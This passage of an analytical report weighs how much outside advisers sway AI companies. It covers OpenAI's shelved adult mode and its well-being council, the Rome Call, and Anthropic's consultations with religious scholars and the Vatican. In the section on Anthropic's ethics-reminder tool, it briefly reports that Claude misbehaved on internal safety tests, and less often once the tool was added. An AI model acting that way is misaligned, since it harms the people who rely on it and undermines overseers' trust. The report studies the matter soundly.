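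Early reports on the shelving attribute little of the decision to the council. The Reuters summary in The Star, *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026), names employees and investors as those who raised concerns. The Next Web also includes the advisers, but its account of them matches the Journal's earlier story about January, so it is weak evidence that they influenced the decision in March.

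### The advice and the leak

The council's private objection failed in January. OpenAI said it would proceed and continued developing the feature. At most, the objection helped employees who wanted to scrap the feature make their case, but no public account of their debate mentions it.

The Journal's story may have had more effect. For two months, hardly anyone outside OpenAI had known that its own experts opposed the feature. Now anyone who searched for adult mode would find the phrase "sexy suicide coach". The company was also defending itself in court over suicides and trying to attract investors at the time. Within about ten days, OpenAI changed the postponement to an indefinite halt and made research on emotional attachment a condition of any launch. Its new explanation was much closer to the council's argument than the one it had given in early March.

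That is suggestive, but the end of Sora and the disclosure of legal risks to investors came in the same ten days. Whatever its reasons, OpenAI would have had an incentive to talk about research, since that sounds better than saying investors saw little money in the idea. If the leak had an effect, it probably brought forward a decision that was already likely.

Advisers with no formal power can also make it legally riskier for a company to ignore them, and the council's private advice could have influenced OpenAI in this way. If OpenAI had launched adult mode and a user had later died after becoming attached to it, the family's lawyers could have asked why the company had overridden a unanimous warning from its own experts. They might have obtained the warning through the court even if no newspaper had. There is no evidence that OpenAI's lawyers raised this risk.

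### Parental controls and Trusted Contact

The council's members had a clearer part in some less controversial features. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted several of them about parental controls, which it introduced in September 2025. They helped it decide which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of those messages. OpenAI was already building the controls, under pressure from lawsuits, so the members influenced how the controls worked but not the decision to build them.

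Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to release in May 2026, extends a similar idea to adults. Users can name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), software flags a conversation, and ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send a short message, which gives the general reason for concern but none of the conversation.

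OpenAI said the council had informed this work, along with a network of more than 260 physicians and the American Psychological Association. With so many advisers, it is impossible to tell what the council added. De Choudhury praised the feature in the announcement, four months after the council had opposed adult mode. OpenAI published this praise itself, whereas the public learned of the council's objection from a newspaper. There is nothing suspicious about an expert supporting a feature that may save lives.

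In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a larger product that includes the earlier controls for teenagers. OpenAI automatically places people in it if they say they are under 18 or its system estimates that they are. Good advice about such a product does little good if the protections don't work. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that tests by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had found that some of the promised guardrails were not working.

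Johansen and the psychologist Andrew Przybylski seem to have left the council, since a later version of OpenAI's announcement lists six members and omits them both. There is little public sign of what the council has done since May. OpenAI still consults other experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a set of tests for chatbots that the company released in September and developed with more than 80 licensed mental health specialists.

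### How the council does on the tests

Adult mode easily passes the first test because it was a specific product that OpenAI had not yet released. The decision on whether to release it is still open.

In January, refusing the council's advice seemed to carry little risk for OpenAI. The members controlled nothing the company needed, and there is no report that any threatened to resign, the step that finally worked at Axon. Accepting the advice would not have cost much either, if the investors were right that the feature had little upside. The council therefore failed this test in January, but came closer to passing once the Journal made the refusal public.

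Before it shelved adult mode, OpenAI had not given up anything it wanted because of these advisers. They had helped with parental controls, but the company had asked for that help and lost nothing by taking it. Shelving adult mode would be the first example only if the council caused it, and the evidence is too weak to show that it did.

The council does better on the question of whether the company influenced its advisers. De Choudhury and Johansen had been fairly hopeful about what AI could do for mental health, yet both belonged to a council that unanimously opposed adult mode. There is no good evidence that working with OpenAI made the members less critical, although the company has benefited from putting the council's name on its safety announcements.

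The council fails all three procedural tests, as far as outsiders can tell. It has not published its advice on adult mode. OpenAI selected the members, and Belanger describes them as experts the company hired. OpenAI's only known response to their objection, reported by the Journal, was that it would go ahead.

Someone who applied the tests in January would have expected OpenAI to launch adult mode despite the council's objection, but OpenAI shelved it. The tests assess only whether advisers have influence, so they could not predict how investors and lawsuits would affect the decision.

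If OpenAI ever revives adult mode, it could show much more clearly how much influence the council has. It has said that research must come first, so it could publish that research, ask the council for a public opinion and respond in writing before setting a date. The members would also have more leverage than they had in January. The public now knows that they opposed the feature, and resigning if OpenAI rejected their advice again would attract far more attention than a warning at a private briefing.

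## Religious leaders and AI companies: the Rome Call, Anthropic and the Vatican

OpenAI's well-being council objected to a specific planned product, whereas religious leaders have mostly discussed broader questions with AI companies, such as what would make a chatbot good. No AI company is known to have built, changed or stopped a product because a religious leader asked it to. The closest case is an experiment at Anthropic, which has courted religious leaders more actively than its competitors. Anthropic has also reportedly urged religious scholars and the Vatican to consider that its Claude models might be conscious.

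### The Rome Call

In February 2020 Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute that applies Catholic teaching about human life to new questions in science and law. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian ministry signed it too. According to the Rome Call's *The Call*, the signatories commit to six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

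Some of the Rome Call's wording is too strict or too loose to guide a company's decisions. Its transparency principle requires AI systems to be "understandable to all". Nobody fully understands how large language models work, including the people who train them, so a company that took this literally could not sell a chatbot. The signatories also want AI that does not have profit or the gradual replacement of workers as its "sole goal", which any company can satisfy by naming another goal.

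The Rome Call's principles come with no assessor, deadline or penalty. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reported at the time that it was unclear how the signatories would implement them. IBM wanted a doctor involved whenever its AI made a medical recommendation, but nothing suggests the Call was the reason. The Global Network Initiative's assessments have many gaps, but its members, unlike the Call's signatories, have to show an outsider some of their decisions.

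The Academy had promised little more than this. In Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, it called the document a first step and a contribution to a common language. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised it for promoting conversation. That conversation has continued. FAO (2021) marked the first anniversary with the other signatories, and in January 2023 Pope Francis (2023) greeted executives from Microsoft and IBM alongside a rabbi and a Muslim sheikh in his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*.

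But neither company is known to have changed a product or refused a customer because of the Call. A manager at Microsoft may have won an internal argument by citing it, but the Call has no reporting requirement, so outsiders would probably never hear about that.

### Anthropic's meetings

Anthropic's talks with Catholic thinkers began in October 2025, according to Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026). A colleague introduced Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, by email to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah, an atheist, was "looking for Catholic voices" on ethical questions about AI. Camosy contacted Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit school. Green visited Anthropic in December with Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest, and both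 returned in January. By May the company had consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026).

The best-documented meeting took place at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 30 and 31 March 2026. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister, runs AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies, and describes the meeting in its *Near the Room Where it Happens*. He and fourteen other Christian scholars met with at least four Anthropic employees. They agreed that they could repeat what they heard but not reveal who was there. Beliefnet (2026), drawing on a Washington Post report, also mentions a private dinner with senior researchers.

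Participants told Scientific American, for its article *The pope is warning about AI*, that the goal was to help refine Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. The company explained how it builds and trains its models, then asked for reactions. One question was what Claude should say to a user close to self-harm. The group heard about two answers from an earlier discussion. A Catholic had suggested that Claude remind the person that they are a child of God and can always repent. A Buddhist had said that the problem is attachment, and that people should remember they have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate both views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

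They also discussed what to do when Claude itself seems to despair. Cootsona's notes include messages in which Claude called itself "broken" after failing at a task, or said it had uninstalled itself. Faith leaders have proposed giving Claude something like the Catholic sacrament of confession, in which it could be forgiven. Green reasoned that people on the internet rarely forgive each other, so a model trained on their writing may not learn that forgiveness is possible.

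A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Mormon and Greek Orthodox participants. Jenna Nicholas, a Baha'i venture capitalist who spent two days at Anthropic that month, wrote in *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (Religion News Service, 2026) that one of the main questions was how to train the model to reduce loneliness rather than make it worse.

### Favourable and critical views

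Anthropic had reason to want allies in March, because the US Department of War had declared it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. That month, Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group led by Camosy, filed a court brief arguing that the Church's moral vision supported Anthropic's position.

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended the March meeting. An essay by Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains technologists, said it would have been understandable for her to suspect that the meeting was cover for a company under pressure. Sullivan said that a year before the meeting she would not have called Anthropic a company that cared about religious ethics. She left convinced that Anthropic was sincere, according to Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site.

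Green also rejects the charge of ethics washing. He argues that religious thinkers would quickly notice if Anthropic were pretending, and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. His opinion deserves some weight because he has seen such work fail. In 2018, the same year Google was preparing its censored search engine for China, he and his colleagues at Santa Clara were developing ethics materials with Google and other companies. He admits that some of those companies "have had trouble with ethics".

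Camosy's case for taking part is more practical. He says that if a company wants ethics to matter around the world, no other institution compares with the Catholic Church. He also thinks the Church would benefit, since people in Silicon Valley would take a papal document on AI more seriously if someone like Olah helped present it.

Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts the value of asking whether executives mean what they say and would rather look at what they do and what their business rewards. That seems like the right way to judge influence, because a company can listen sincerely and then do what it had already planned. Geron's theologians were sincere too. Even Green told Scientific American that after his meeting it was unclear what anyone should do with the information.

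Other critics worry about the effect on the religions themselves. *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, who objects to treating religion as a rule book. Keane argues that if a company assumes every faith contains moral principles it can extract, it will favour faiths based on scripture, which in practice means Judaism, Christianity and Islam. He thinks it will also distort faiths whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

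Anthropic partly answers this by saying it wants to learn how good character forms, not to align Claude with any one tradition. Green describes the aim as giving Claude a disposition to behave well instead of a list of prohibitions. But the difficulty remains in the example of the despairing user. The Catholic's answer depends on the person having a soul and the Buddhist's on their not having one, so a blend might misrepresent both. Confession raises a similar problem, because Catholics confess to a priest who they believe can absolve them on God's behalf, and it isn't clear how much of this would remain if a program sent Claude a forgiving message.

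### The encyclical and the question of consciousness

On 29 September 2026 the New York Times published a report by Elizabeth Dias that made the meetings look less one-sided. According to a summary by Hale (2026), who writes the Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo, Anthropic had held private meetings and calls with religious scholars since autumn 2025, many of them under nondisclosure agreements, to raise the possibility that its models "might be conscious or have moral status". A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as people and animals do.

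Anthropic had openly taken this possibility seriously. In the constitution it published in January, it called Claude's moral status and consciousness "deeply uncertain". But in its public statement in May, it described the meetings as a way to learn about character and did not mention consciousness.

Participants differ on what was discussed. Green said that sentience was not central to the March discussions, according to a Washington Post story carried by Business Report (2026). An anonymous participant said that participants spent most of the time with the team that studies how Claude works internally, which Olah leads. By this account, some employees did not want to rule out that they were creating something to which they owed a moral duty, while others did not find that way of thinking useful. Camosy recalled that Claude's moral status came up at another gathering. The Times covered about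 a year of meetings and calls, so all these accounts could be right.

The disagreement became more serious over *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. An encyclical is among the highest forms of papal teaching. Leo presented this one in person on 25 May 2026, which no pope had done before, according to the National Catholic Reporter (2026). He called for AI to be "disarmed" and compared this with the Church's long campaign against nuclear weapons. The Vatican had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to speak at the launch, but he declined and Olah went instead.

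A few days before the launch, Olah read an advance copy. Paragraph 99 states that AI systems have no body and no experiences, and "do not feel joy or pain". The Times reported that Olah was so alarmed that he proposed pulling Anthropic out of the event, according to Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. He went anyway, and two participants told the Times that he and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that Olah decided to support the event despite disagreeing, and felt responsible for voicing his concerns. Anthropic declined to discuss its conversations with the Vatican, according to The News International's *Could AI be conscious?* (2026).

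Leo did not change his position. Hale thinks Olah acted in good faith but treats the lobbying as an attempt to edit Church doctrine. The passages that Catholic Culture quotes support a milder reading. They describe Olah asking the advisers to consider a possibility when it was probably too late to change the text.

Olah also made the argument publicly. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he told the Vatican audience that researchers he leads had repeatedly found states inside the models that "functionally mirror" emotions such as joy, fear and grief. He said he did not know what this meant but thought it deserved further discernment. He was politely disagreeing with paragraph 99 while the pope sat nearby. The audience could not have known that he had nearly stayed away because of that paragraph.

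The near-withdrawal is fairly good evidence that Olah's concern was sincere. Gizmodo called the appearance arguably one of Anthropic's strongest public relations moves, and a company that only wanted the pope's blessing would hardly have considered giving up the appearance over one paragraph. It also isn't obvious that Anthropic gains from the idea that Claude might be conscious. The idea might make Claude seem more impressive, but it could also oblige the company to limit how it uses and sells its models.

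Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, welcomed Anthropic's interest in ethics. But he feared that Olah's appearance might make the Vatican seem to endorse the view that superintelligent AI is acceptable as long as its makers can understand what it is thinking.

The nondisclosure agreements are harder to defend. In the same speech, Olah said the world needs "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". Scholars who have signed such an agreement may not be free to do that. Anthropic may have shown them unpublished research, which would justify some secrecy. But it gives the technical evaluators at METR much deeper access and still lets them publish their conclusions.

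David Decosimo, who teaches ethics and religion at the University of North Carolina, complained that Anthropic had courted religious leaders under these agreements "all while wining & dining them to the max". The Times reported that one group had dinner at an expensive San Francisco restaurant and received a handwritten note, a coffee mug and an orange-bound copy of the constitution. The Cosmos Institute reported that several people who received bound copies thought Anthropic had designed them to look like scripture.

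The dinner and mug that Anthropic gave its guests are modest next to the fees that Axon offered its board members, most of whom still resigned in protest. Hospitality matters more when guests are also expected to keep secrets. Green, Cootsona, Sullivan and Nicholas have all written or spoken warmly about their visits, but Anthropic chose whom to invite, and a guest who left unimpressed might not be allowed to explain why.

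### What changed at Anthropic

The constitution is the most likely place to find religious influence, because Anthropic uses it to train Claude. Anthropic lists 17 outside commenters in the acknowledgements, including Green, McGuire and Paul Tighe, a bishop who works at the Vatican. It says the input it received improved the document "immensely", but it doesn't credit any passage to these three. It does say that its own models wrote the first draft of some of the text.

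Green, at least, also had little time to influence the constitution, which Anthropic published in January. He came to the company through Camosy, whom Olah had first contacted in October. Any effect of the March meeting would appear in a later version, but no published change is known to have come from it.

Anthropic does describe one idea that came out of these conversations. In a session with scholars who study neuroscience and character formation, the discussion kept returning to how other people help someone behave well. A mentor, for example, can act as an outside conscience when a person is under pressure to betray their values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether something similar would help a model, so they gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments.

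Claude tended to use the tool just before taking an action with serious consequences, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making process, Claude misbehaved markedly less on several of the company's internal tests. They did not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from stopping to think.

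This result is real and more specific than anything known to have come from the Rome Call. But Anthropic's announcement included no figures and did not say whether the scholars were religious or whether the tool would be put into the Claude that customers use. Testing an idea falls short of making a concrete decision. Anthropic also loses nothing by crediting its guests, and its researchers might have thought of the tool without the session.

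Work on confession has progressed less. According to The Catholic Herald, Olah is interested in how imitating the sacrament might affect a model's understanding of itself, but Anthropic has not published an experiment on it. Green says the company is "looking for what works" and may try religious ideas to see whether they improve Claude's behaviour. That is a reasonable way to develop a product, but it means Anthropic decides what counts as an improvement.

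Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for certain purposes was a concrete and costly decision, but the company had already made it when the theologians filed their brief in support. They apparently agreed with the decision, so there was nothing improper about helping. The company benefited from their moral authority, but there is no sign that they influenced the refusal.

### What changed among the religious leaders

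Several participants had a higher opinion of Anthropic after meeting its staff. Sullivan is the clearest example, because she has described her earlier doubts. The effect of the meetings on the advisers' opinions is therefore better documented than the effect on Claude. This doesn't show that Anthropic manipulated anyone, since people often change their minds for good reasons when they learn more about a company.

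There is less evidence that Anthropic persuaded anyone about consciousness. Hale describes Camosy as a professor who took the question seriously. But Camosy had argued in a 2013 book that Christians should extend more moral concern to animals, so he may have been unusually open to the idea before he heard from Olah.

The Vatican offers the strongest evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic has captured its advisers. The pope accepted the company's help in presenting the encyclical, thanked Olah by name and still denied that AI has experiences. He could do this easily because the Church does not depend on Anthropic for money, access or an audience. An individual scholar who hopes to be invited back has more to lose by disagreeing.

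### Other AI companies

The Vatican was talking to technology companies before Anthropic existed. Around 2016 it began the Minerva Dialogues, a series of conversations in Rome whose participants included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had private audiences with Pope Francis. Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have also met with the Vatican, and the Associated Press describes Microsoft's religious outreach as vigorous.

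OpenAI and Anthropic took part in a 2026 roundtable with faith leaders, some of whom hoped to draw up common principles for AI. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who attended, told the Associated Press that "religious communities see priorities differently" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Altman has suggested that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. Keane's objection applies more strongly to this idea than to Anthropic's approach. Some moral disagreements have no midpoint, and somebody at OpenAI would have to choose the weights. An average also gives religious leaders no special role, since OpenAI could survey their views without meeting them.

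Hale has talked to people who do religious outreach at the leading AI companies and was sometimes unimpressed. One man, a key contact for Catholics, did not know what an encyclical was and kept calling the pope Leo XII. Hale does not say which company the man worked for. One badly prepared employee proves little about a company, but it is hard to advise people who don't know what kind of advice they are getting.

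None of these contacts is known to have changed a product. Many clergy would have had firm views on OpenAI's erotic chat feature, but the published accounts of why the company shelved it do not mention religious leaders.

### How these engagements do on the tests

The Rome Call fails most of the tests. It doesn't concern any decision that Microsoft or IBM has yet to make, neither company would suffer much by ignoring it, and neither is known to have given up anything because of it. Its text is public, but signatories don't have to answer to anyone for how they apply it.

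Anthropic's consultations fail some of the tests too. As far as outsiders can tell, religious advice has not led the company to give up anything it wanted. Anthropic chose the participants itself, and many of them signed nondisclosure agreements, although those at the March meeting could repeat what they heard. The company has not published a list of its guests' recommendations with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one.

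The Vatican does much better on procedure, because Anthropic did not choose or pay Pope Leo, and he published his criticism. But he called for disarming AI in general terms and did not name a decision for any one company to make. Olah praised the encyclical at its launch but did not say what Anthropic would do about this demand.

It is too early to judge whether the consultations concern a decision that is still open. Anthropic says it will revise the constitution, so religious advisers could still change how it trains Claude. A possible obstacle, Cootsona notes, is that there is "no single room where AI decisions are made". Advice about Claude's character may have to pass through many people before it affects anything, and if it is dropped along the way, the advisers may never find out where.

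How much a company would lose by ignoring religious leaders is also uncertain. Anthropic has publicly asked for moral voices that commercial incentives "cannot bend", and it would be embarrassed if several of its guests announced that it had ignored them. None is known to have threatened this. That doesn't show that the guests lack leverage, since Axon's board also seemed to have little until its members resigned.

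Who influenced whom is the hardest question to judge. So far Anthropic has received a supportive court brief, a place beside the pope and several favourable accounts from its guests, while the guests can point to one experiment that may not have been their idea. Anthropic appears to have gained more, but most of these people seem to have supported it because they agreed with it, and the Church did not give way on the question Olah cared about most.

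The advisers could make the next year more informative by asking Anthropic to study whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it, publish the result and say what it would change if Claude made its users worse at thinking for themselves. Religious communities have long experience of forming people's habits and judgement, so they are well suited to make this request. When the Cosmos Institute's essayist asked Jack Clark, another co-founder, about this effect, Clark said that Anthropic had not measured it. The essayist complains that the company has worked hard on Claude's character while neglecting Claude's effect on the character of its users, though Nicholas's account of the discussion about loneliness suggests that this is somewhat unfair.
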